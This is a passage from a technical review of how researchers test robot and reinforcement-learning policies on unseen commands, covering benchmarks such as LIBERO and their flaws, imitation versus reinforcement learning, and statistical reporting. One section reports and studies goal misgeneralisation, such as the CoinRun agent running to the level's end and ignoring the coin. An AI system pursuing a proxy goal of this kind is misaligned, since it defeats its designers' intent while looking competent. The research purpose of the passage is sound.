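The network receives the mixture xₜ, the command and earlier frames, and learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀, the direction from noise to the real recording. To act, it starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction in a few steps until it has a video and a set of actions. After the robot carries out the actions, real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the predicted video do not build up from one piece to the next.

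At first each prediction took 5.7 seconds, which was far too long because it covered only 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues made the process 38 times faster, so that two high-end processors can produce about seven predictions per second. One of the changes, cutting the number of steps from four to one, lowered the robot's progress on a table-clearing task from 83% to 74%.

DreamZero was trained on about 500 hours of recordings of a remote-controlled two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, working in 22 places such as homes, shops and offices. The recordings cover many different activities with little repetition. In a smaller experiment on easy, familiar tasks, training on varied data led to 50% task progress, compared with 33% for the same number of hours of repetitive data.

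#### What counted as unseen

Ye and colleagues define a task by its motion and its type of object. For a robot trained to fold a red shirt, folding a black shirt of another size is a familiar task, but folding socks is a new one because it requires a different motion. This standard is stricter than counting a task as new when only the wording or colour changes. The ten unseen tasks included ironing, painting with a brush, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin.

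All the tests used rooms and objects that were absent from training, so the unseen tasks differed from training in both surroundings and command. Tests of familiar tasks under the same conditions provide a baseline. Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two leading vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, which they trained further on the same data. The table gives average progress through each task, with partial credit for incomplete attempts.

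| Test on the AgiBot | Attempts per model | DreamZero | Best pretrained vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, new rooms and objects | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Unseen tasks, new rooms and objects | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |

DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the other models on the unseen tasks, but it led by a similar factor on the familiar ones. Its score on unseen tasks was 64% of its score on familiar tasks, compared with 59% for the other models. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from being a better robot policy in unfamiliar rooms, with only a small extra advantage on new tasks. Ranking by the generalisation gap would instead favour the other models, whose scores were 11 points lower on unseen tasks, compared with 23 points for DreamZero. The unseen tasks may also have been inherently harder or easier than the familiar ones.

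Partial credit overstates how well the weaker models follow new commands. Ye and colleagues noticed that the pretrained vision-language-action models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the command. A robot told to untie a shoe's laces earns some credit for reaching for the shoe, even though it would have done the same if told to polish it.

Ye and colleagues also counted complete successes on a second robot, the single-armed Franka. They used 20 tasks whose verbs did not occur in the training data, with two attempts at each.

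| Model | Average progress | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 49% | 9 of 40 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 5 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 33% | 3 of 40 |

With so few attempts, the differences between the models in complete successes could be due to chance. The low totals are more informative. Even the best of the three models completed fewer than a quarter of its attempts at commands with new verbs.

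The tasks did not appear in DreamZero's robot data, but its video generator may have been trained on footage of them, since many web videos show people ironing clothes and shaking hands. The other models may have had an advantage too, because Ye and colleagues could not rule out that those models' earlier robot training included some of the tasks.

DreamZero's predicted video makes its failures easier to diagnose. The robot usually did what the video showed, and most failures began with a wrong video. If the command is to untie a shoelace and the video shows the gripper lifting the shoe, the model has misinterpreted the task or has not learned how to do it. If the video is right and the robot still fails, the error is in converting the video into movement.

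This also suggests that showing the model more video could help. Ye and colleagues recorded nine of the unseen tasks eight times each, either with another robot or with a person wearing a camera. They then trained DreamZero further on the videos, without any action data. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with 20 minutes of robot video and to 54.3% with 12 minutes of human video. The standard errors were between 8 and 10 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The scores after this training are not zero-shot, because the videos demonstrated the test tasks.

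### Can a robot pass the test without the command?

Tests on physical robots are slow, so most comparisons use simulations. LIBERO, one of the most popular simulated benchmarks, was introduced in 2023 and has four groups of ten household tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Researchers usually train policies on demonstrations of these tasks and then test them with the same commands. The best success rates, which are above 98%, therefore measure how well a policy has learned its training tasks rather than how well it follows new commands.

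*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the results of replacing every command with a generic phrase such as "do something". The table compares π0 alone with π0 plus the paper's steering method, which is meant to make policies more robust to changes in wording.

| Group of tasks | π0 | π0 with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 29.2% | 79.0% |
| Object | 43.4% | 96.2% |
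| Goal | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Long | 30.2% | 69.4% |
| Average | 26.3% | 62.5% |

The steered policy completed 96.2% of the Object tasks, although a policy that depended on the command could only have guessed which task to do. The scene alone must therefore have been enough to identify the task. All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the scene doesn't show which one to do. A policy that picked one of them at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed 10% of the time, and both versions did worse than that.

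A high LIBERO average is therefore poor evidence that a policy follows commands, since a policy can reach 62.5% without receiving one. The steering method's higher scores here show that the policy is better at doing the usual task in a familiar scene, not that it follows commands better. The Goal group is the only part of LIBERO where a high score clearly requires the command.

#### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

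*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the command, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes to the viewpoint or starting position reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the wording had little effect, and after further experiments Fei and colleagues concluded that the models tended to ignore the command altogether.

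Blanking the command tests whether a policy uses the words, because only a policy that uses them should fail. Asking for a different task in the same scene also tests this. Rewording the command does not, because a policy that handles paraphrases and one that ignores the words will both behave as before.

LIBERO-PRO, another altered version from 2025, includes changes of this second kind. Models that had scored over 90% on the original tasks fell to 0% in its hardest settings. They kept making the same grasping movements when the target object was replaced with something else, and even when the command was replaced with nonsense. They had evidently memorised which movements go with which scene.

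Papers often describe results on LIBERO-Plus as zero-shot. *LoopVLA* (2026) explains that this means the policy gets no further training on the altered scenes. Six of the seven kinds of change leave the command unchanged, and the seventh mostly rewords it. LIBERO-Plus therefore mainly tests how well a policy handles new surroundings, and its overall scores provide little evidence of how well it handles new tasks.

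Newer models do much better on it. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 scores 84.6% overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for a model that, like DreamZero, predicts future observations as well as actions. It scores 91.2% with reworded commands and 96.2% with new starting positions, compared with 98.2% on the unaltered tasks.

*RoboSeed* (2026) gives full counts for another recent model, ABot-M0.

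| Test | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 1,935 of 2,000 | 96.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 8,027 of 10,030 | 80.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus, reworded commands only | 1,289 of 1,537 | 83.9% |

The wording of commands affected ABot-M0's behaviour, and unfamiliar wording sometimes caused it to fail. If the model simply ignored words, rewording would have made no difference. A different mix of tasks cannot explain the whole drop, since even the model's weakest group on the original benchmark scored 92%. *RoboSeed* rightly cautions that the remaining 83.9% does not show that the model understands all variations in language.

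A robot can also score well on reworded commands because a separate component interprets them. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes a system in which a planner first turns the command into simple steps, so the part that controls the arm never receives the unusual wording. Li and colleagues tried something similar with π0.5 by rewriting negated commands. This is a sensible design, but the test then measures how well the planner interprets language.

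### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Nearly all of these robot policies learn by imitation, which is known to let small errors compound. If the robot drifts slightly off the demonstrated path, it reaches a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, where its next action is likely to be worse. Reinforcement learning lets the policy make such mistakes during training and learn to recover from them.

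Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared training on demonstrations with reinforcement learning on one kind of task, putting an object from a table into a container. They first trained OpenVLA on 140 demonstrations. One version then trained on more demonstrations, and the other trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards for completing stages of the task. The reinforcement-learning version took about 42 hours on one processor. PPO, which Carta and colleagues had used for their text agent, worked better than DPO and GRPO, two algorithms popular for language models.

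Liu and colleagues trained on 16 tables, 16 objects and varied positions. For the tests, they added five tables, nine objects, 16 containers and 16 distracting textures. They sorted the tests into three groups.

| Kind of novelty | What changed | Reinforcement learning compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Table, textures, image noise | About the same |
| Semantics | Objects, containers, wording; choosing the right one of two objects or containers | Moderately better |
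| Execution | Starting positions of the robot and objects; an object that moves during the attempt | Much better |

The benefit was largest in the execution tests, which use familiar commands. It was smaller in the semantic tests, the only ones with new task specifications, and part of it may have nothing to do with language. A new object brings both a new word and a new shape, so a policy that recovers well from failed grasps will do better with unfamiliar shapes even if it understands no more words than before. Choosing between two objects tests understanding more directly, because a robot that grasps well but ignores the command will often pick up the wrong one.

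Every command in the study also required the same motion. The results are therefore evidence about new nouns and new wording, but they do not show whether reinforcement learning would help a robot follow a command with a new verb, such as "iron" or "untie".

Later papers mostly repeat the same assessment. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that reinforcement learning helps particularly with semantic understanding and robust execution. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning requires far more training resources. *VLA-RFT* (2025) reduced this requirement by training the policy in a learned simulator, which predicts the camera images that would follow from the policy's actions. After 400 training steps, the policy outperformed strong policies trained by imitation, both overall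 and on new combinations of familiar elements.

The scores on LIBERO-Plus are less encouraging for reinforcement learning. RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to a policy trained by imitation, scored 70.4% overall, while the imitation-trained OpenVLA-OFT scored 71.4%. The comparison was not controlled, but many of the benchmark's changes are visual, and the result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that reinforcement learning gave no advantage under visual changes.

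### What fine-tuning can erase

The ability to follow new commands comes largely from pretraining, and further training can damage it. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which a policy that had learned ten tasks was trained further on demonstrations of new ones. Its success rate reached 93% on the new tasks but fell from 90.8% to 16.6% on the old ones, with six of them dropping to zero. A policy that can no longer do tasks it was trained on has probably also lost its ability to follow unseen commands.

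*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) measured how much general visual knowledge a vision-language model loses when it is trained only on robot data. The model's score on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary question-answering data did not prevent the decline. The 0.04% score probably overstates the loss, because the questions have yes-or-no answers and a model that guessed would do far better. The trained model had most likely stopped giving usable answers, and some of its knowledge of objects may have survived.

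Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained vision-language-action models on one task after another with reinforcement learning. The models forgot little and still generalised well to tasks they had not been trained on. They forgot a lot when supervised training was used instead.

The proposed explanation is that supervised training can require large changes to the network, because it makes the demonstrated action more likely even if the model would almost never have chosen it. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own actions and training strengthens the ones that work, so the model stays closer to what it could already do. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough, because the models still forgot heavily if they lacked large-scale pretraining or if training updated all their weights instead of small added layers.

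Imitation can get some of the same protection by training on the policy's own behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, the robot records itself carrying out commands it can already follow, then rehearses these recordings while it learns from new human demonstrations. With only 30 human demonstrations, or 2.2 minutes of recording, a physical robot learned the new tasks and could still pick up and place other objects on command. Those other commands were no longer unseen, since the policy had trained on its own attempts at them.

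## How the tests compare

The tests of unseen task specifications differ in nearly everything that can affect a score.

| Test | Form of the specification | What the experimenters withheld | What the designers supplied | What counts as success | How scores are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft lists | List of short commands | 11 of 35 instructions, and all lists longer than four | Analogies between tasks, including held-out ones | Finishing the whole list in order | Mean over the best 10 of 20 training runs |
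| Simulated room | Short English command | Pairings of known nouns with "lift", "put" or "not" | A reward for each training command | Meeting the condition with the correct object | Mean accuracy, over five trained agents in some tests |
| Temporal-logic policies, tested by their developers | LTL formula | Particular formulas, some of them longer or with new conditions | Propositions, exact labels and, in most methods, a program that splits the formula into steps | Making the formula true | Mean over test formulas |
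| Shared temporal-logic benchmarks | LTL formula | Test formulas chosen separately from the training tasks | As above, plus reduced observations for one method | Making the formula true, or visits to accepting states | Mean over formulas for each policy, then over policies |
| Reward functions | Vector calculated from rewards | All the test reward functions | Training data, states labelled with rewards and sometimes features | Return relative to an algorithm trained on that reward, or reaching a goal | Mean over tasks |
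| XLand | Logical formula about the current state | Test worlds and test games, including recoloured copies | 212 relations, with their true values during training | Return relative to the best known return | Percentiles from 0 to 50 |
| SIMA 2 | English instruction | Whole games | Pretrained model and recordings of people playing | Game state, on-screen message or human raters | Share of tasks completed, or number of task categories |
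| Robot manipulation | English command | Motions and types of object, or only nouns and wording | Pretrained model and demonstrations | Finishing the task, or partial credit for progress | Mean over attempts, sometimes only two per task |

These differences make percentages hard to compare between rows. An agent that completes nineteen of twenty Minecraft instructions is scored as a failure, while a robot that only reaches for the right shoe may earn partial credit. The word "task" also varies in meaning. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) report better generalisation to "unseen tasks", but these are new levels of Procgen games with the same rules and rewards as the training levels, so the results are evidence about new surroundings.

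### Succeeding without the command

Suppose a robot always has a red mug and a grey bowl in front of it, and always picks up the mug because it stands out. If 80% of the commands ask for the mug, the robot scores 80%. If an experimenter then swaps "mug" and "bowl" in every command, the robot still picks up the mug and scores 20%. A robot that followed its commands, and could pick up both objects equally well, would get the same score both times.

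The two scores can also reveal a robot that follows only some of its commands. If it follows a fraction f of them, takes the mug the rest of the time and never drops anything, it scores

original commands: f + 0.8(1 − f)

swapped commands: f + 0.2(1 − f)

The difference between the two scores is 0.6(1 − f). If the robot scores 90% on the original test and then 60%, the difference is 0.3 and f is 0.5, so it ignores half of its commands despite the high first score.

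The swap changes the average only because the original commands favour one object. If they asked for each object equally often, the robot that always takes the mug would score 50% before and after the swap. The experimenter would then have to check whether a different command in the same scene leads the robot to a different object.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot policies in LIBERO's Object scenes. With the original commands, each policy succeeded in at least 98% of attempts. The researchers then asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach, and that had also appeared in training. The policies went for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0% of attempts, and for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3%.

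The commands still had some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced them with unrelated sentences, the success rate of one policy, π0.5, fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Simple classifiers could also identify the object named in the command from the networks' internal activity. But a policy can do worse with a nonsense command and still not follow a different valid one, so only a test with a valid alternative command shows whether the words determine which task the robot does.

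Another test removes the command. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the average LIBERO score of the policy OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.1% to 69.1% without a command. But the score fell to 10.0% in the Goal group, where the scene does not identify the task.

Whether a policy follows commands can also depend on the scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested policies with swapped commands. One type of policy completed the requested task in 97% of attempts in a scene where only the command identified the task, but in 0% where the layout also did. Training a single policy on both kinds of scene gave similar results, 98% and 0%. The policy had evidently learned to use the command only where the layout did not identify the task, so a good result in an ambiguous scene does not guarantee that a policy will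 follow commands in other scenes.

Some commands are easy to satisfy by accident. *CAST* (2025) describes a navigation policy that largely ignored language but could still "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions was enough. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to exclude such cases in *InstructMove*. Every scene in their benchmark allows at least two plausible actions, only one of which matches the command. In one group of tasks, the robot has to pick up one of six objects from different categories, so a random choice would be right about 17% of the time.

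### Competent at the wrong task

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies failures in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, a robot asked for the mug might skilfully bring the bowl. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

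Their best-known example is CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent usually avoided the obstacles, ignored the coin and ran to the end. The agent had received the correct reward throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in the training levels.

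A success rate does not show how an agent failed. Two robots might each bring the requested object in 20% of attempts, but in the other 80%, the first brings the wrong object and the second drops what it picks up. More practice at grasping would help only the second robot.

To tell whether an agent failed because it was incapable or because it pursued a different task, the experimenter has to score each attempt on that other task as well. Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck, and separately how often it reached the end of the level without the coin it was meant to collect. Since an agent running to the end may touch the coin by accident, they also measured how often a policy that could not see the coin would do so.

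The table applies the same idea to robots given a new command in a familiar scene. The last column is 100% minus the other two, assuming no attempt completed both tasks.

| Policy | Source and setting | Requested task | Scene's usual task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Jiang and colleagues, simulation | 11.5% | 69.5% | 19.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Jiang and colleagues, simulation | 0.5% | 90.9% | 8.6% |
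| FastWAM | Jiang and colleagues, simulation | 0.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| π0.5 | Jiang and colleagues, physical robot | 5.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| π0.5 | Xie and Alanwar | 28% | 30% | 42% |

FastWAM completed the usual task instead of the specified one in 95% of attempts, so its success rate of 0% does not reflect a general inability to perform tasks. When π0.5 failed in Xie and Alanwar's test, it more often completed neither task than the wrong one.

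*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is also capable of the intended task in the test setting, because doing the wrong task well does not prove that it could have done the right one. An agent counts as capable if a little further training or prompting would make it do the task well. In the paper's main example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

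Removing the object that a robot policy has learned to pick up gives some evidence of whether the policy can carry out a new command. Fang and colleagues gave three policies new commands in familiar scenes, and the policies succeeded in 20.0% of attempts on average. Average success on the same commands rose to 40.0% when that object was removed. At least part of the original failure therefore came from the policies going for the wrong object, though most attempts failed even without it.

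Scoring an agent on an alternative task shows what it learned only if the experimenter thinks of the right alternative. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through on all 114 occasions when it reached the wall.

They also propose a formal test that does not require naming the wrong goal in advance. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary policy with no goal. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong place was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. An agent heading for the right place also scored 0.9999, so the definition also requires a low test reward. *A Definition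 of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never formally specifies how low. The probabilities are also impractical to calculate in large environments.

#### How rare can the telling examples be?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study how many training examples must separate the right goal from the wrong one. In one of their games, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose it is somewhere else in a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, so it loses at most α on average. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, then

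α ≤ ε

is enough for the corner-seeking mouse to pass as fully trained.

In two of the three games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, ordinary training taught the agent the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, about 1% was enough. They also measured the agent's return on the wrong goal, which was high, confirming that the agent had learned that goal. Choosing training mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return usually reduced the number of mazes needed that distinguished the two goals. This method worked less well in a game about keys and chests, where the best possible return was hard to estimate.

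For a robot, the most informative training examples are scenes that appear with more than one command. If such scenes are rare, a policy that ignores commands can still do well in training. Xie and Alanwar's results suggest that the overall share of these scenes is not the only factor, because a policy that can distinguish them from scenes with a single command can learn to follow commands only in the scenes that have several.

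### Test tasks that are easier or harder

The generalisation gap compares different tasks, so it mixes the effect of novelty with any difference in difficulty. One way to separate them is to train a second policy with the training and test tasks exchanged. Suppose a robot washes cups successfully in 90% of attempts if it has practised and 80% if it has not. For pans, which are harder, the figures are 60% and 50%. Novelty costs 10 points in both cases, but the gaps are very different:

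practise cups, test on pans: 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40

practise pans, test on cups: 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20

Their average is 0.10, which is the true drop in performance caused by the tasks being new. An experimenter who used only one split would have concluded either that the policy generalises badly or that it does better on new tasks than on practised ones, depending on the split.

Training a second policy is often impractical, but a reference score can help instead. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test mazes had no solution, so they used agents trained only on that kind of maze as a guide to the highest achievable return. The hand-designed rule for subtask graphs and the per-instruction calculations for longer lists and formulas serve a similar purpose.

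### Practised parts and built-in answers

A specification can be new as a whole even if the policy was trained on every part of it. The most direct check is to count what is new in the input the policy receives. This input includes the current subgoal in some temporal-logic methods and the agent's own goal in XLand.

Experimenters usually cannot inspect a pretrained model's earlier training data, so they cannot make this count for it. Zhao and colleagues kept some categories of object out of their training set, and π0.5 did almost as well on these as on familiar ones. They trained it on only 100 episodes per task, partly to preserve its abilities from pretraining. The result is good evidence that π0.5 can pick up objects absent from those episodes, but similar objects may well have appeared in its pretraining data.

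Reusing parts of the training tasks in a test is less of a problem when the policy fails. Jiang and colleagues deliberately used objects from training, so the failures are harder to attribute to unfamiliar words or shapes.

Designers can also supply part of the solution by hand, as with the analogies for "interact with" in Minecraft and GenZ-LTL's reduced observations. Both results are still informative because the researchers also tested the systems without this help. It is also useful to test the hand-written part without the trained network, as Sohn and colleagues did with their rule for subtask graphs.

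Such help is legitimate. Kirk and colleagues argue that no method can generalise to new contexts without some assumption about how they resemble those seen in training, since it is easy to invent a problem where nothing learned in training applies. They complain that researchers often leave these assumptions unstated, which makes it hard to understand why a method generalised.

### Too few training runs

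Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times per game, whereas most published results came from three or five runs. They drew small samples from these runs and recalculated the usual summary, the median score across games. The median varied so much that at least one published ranking may have been reversed. They estimate that a reliable median would need 50 to 100 runs.

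Few groups can do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single number. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, draws runs at random for each task, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives the range. This worked well with ten runs, but with three the range was too narrow.

They also warn against comparing results that were selected in different ways. Some researchers report the final score, and others report the best score at any point in training or across runs. On the Atari benchmark, this choice made more difference than the choice of algorithm. The Minecraft averages over the best runs therefore can't be compared directly with averages over all runs.

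The same problem affects tests of generalisation. On Procgen, one method that its developers presented as an improvement on Prioritized Level Replay had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen game.

Robotics researchers often test a single trained policy many times. Zhao and colleagues report that repeated evaluations differed by at most five percentage points, but this does not show how much the score would change if they trained the policy again.

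### Means or robust averages?

Agarwal and colleagues recommend averaging scores across tasks with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Jackermeier and colleagues follow much of their advice but use the ordinary mean, because a robust average such as the interquartile mean may discard the hardest tasks as outliers.

If a policy scores 1 on six tasks and 0 on two, its mean score is 0.75, but its median is 1. Its interquartile mean is also 1, because that measure drops the two zeros and two of the ones. The two zeros are the most important result for someone who wants to know whether the policy can carry out any command.

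The ordinary mean has a different weakness on Atari, where a single game can dominate it. Scores are measured relative to a human player, who counts as 1, and have no upper limit. Two algorithms scored above 50 on *James Bond*, which alone adds more than 0.9 to each algorithm's mean over 55 games. A success rate cannot exceed 1, so no single task can dominate the mean like this. The mean therefore seems the better choice for success rates, but counts with no upper limit, such as visits to accepting states, need more care.

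The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Agarwal and colleagues recommend a second measure, the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. If the target is 1 and no score can exceed it, the gap equals 1 minus the mean.

The bootstrap from the Atari study needs a change when one policy attempts every task. That study drew runs separately for each game, which made sense because each game had its own training runs. But suppose five of ten general policies succeed at all ten test tasks and the other five fail at all of them. Drawing scores separately for each task would mix good and bad policies and give a standard error of about 0.05 for the average, whereas drawing whole policies gives about 0.16. This is the reason to treat the policy as the statistical unit, as Jackermeier and colleagues do.

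Agarwal and colleagues also plot the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. Like XLand's percentiles, this plot shows failures that an average can't show. With only ten or twenty test tasks, a table of each task's score is simpler.

### What a report should state

Much of the information a reader needs costs little to provide. Swapping commands requires no further training, and a video of each attempt is usually enough to see which task the robot did. A report of a zero-shot result should state:

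- What input the policy itself receives, and what the system does between receiving the specification and taking its first action. This includes any translation, search, labelled rewards, demonstrations or practice.
- The rule for withholding tasks, such as "no training command combined 'wash' with 'cup'", and what is known about the data used in any pretraining.
- Whether the test also changes the surroundings and, if so, how the policy does on familiar commands with the same changes.
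- What the designers supplied about the meaning of symbols or the relations between tasks, and the score without that help.
- How many different tasks are possible in each test scene, and the score when the command asks for another of them.
- How often the agent completed the requested task, a different task or neither.
- A reference score that shows how difficult the test tasks are, for example from a policy trained on them.
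- How many policies the researchers trained, whether they selected the best ones, and how many tasks and attempts each policy had.
- The score on each task, and an interval for the average that treats each trained policy as one observation.
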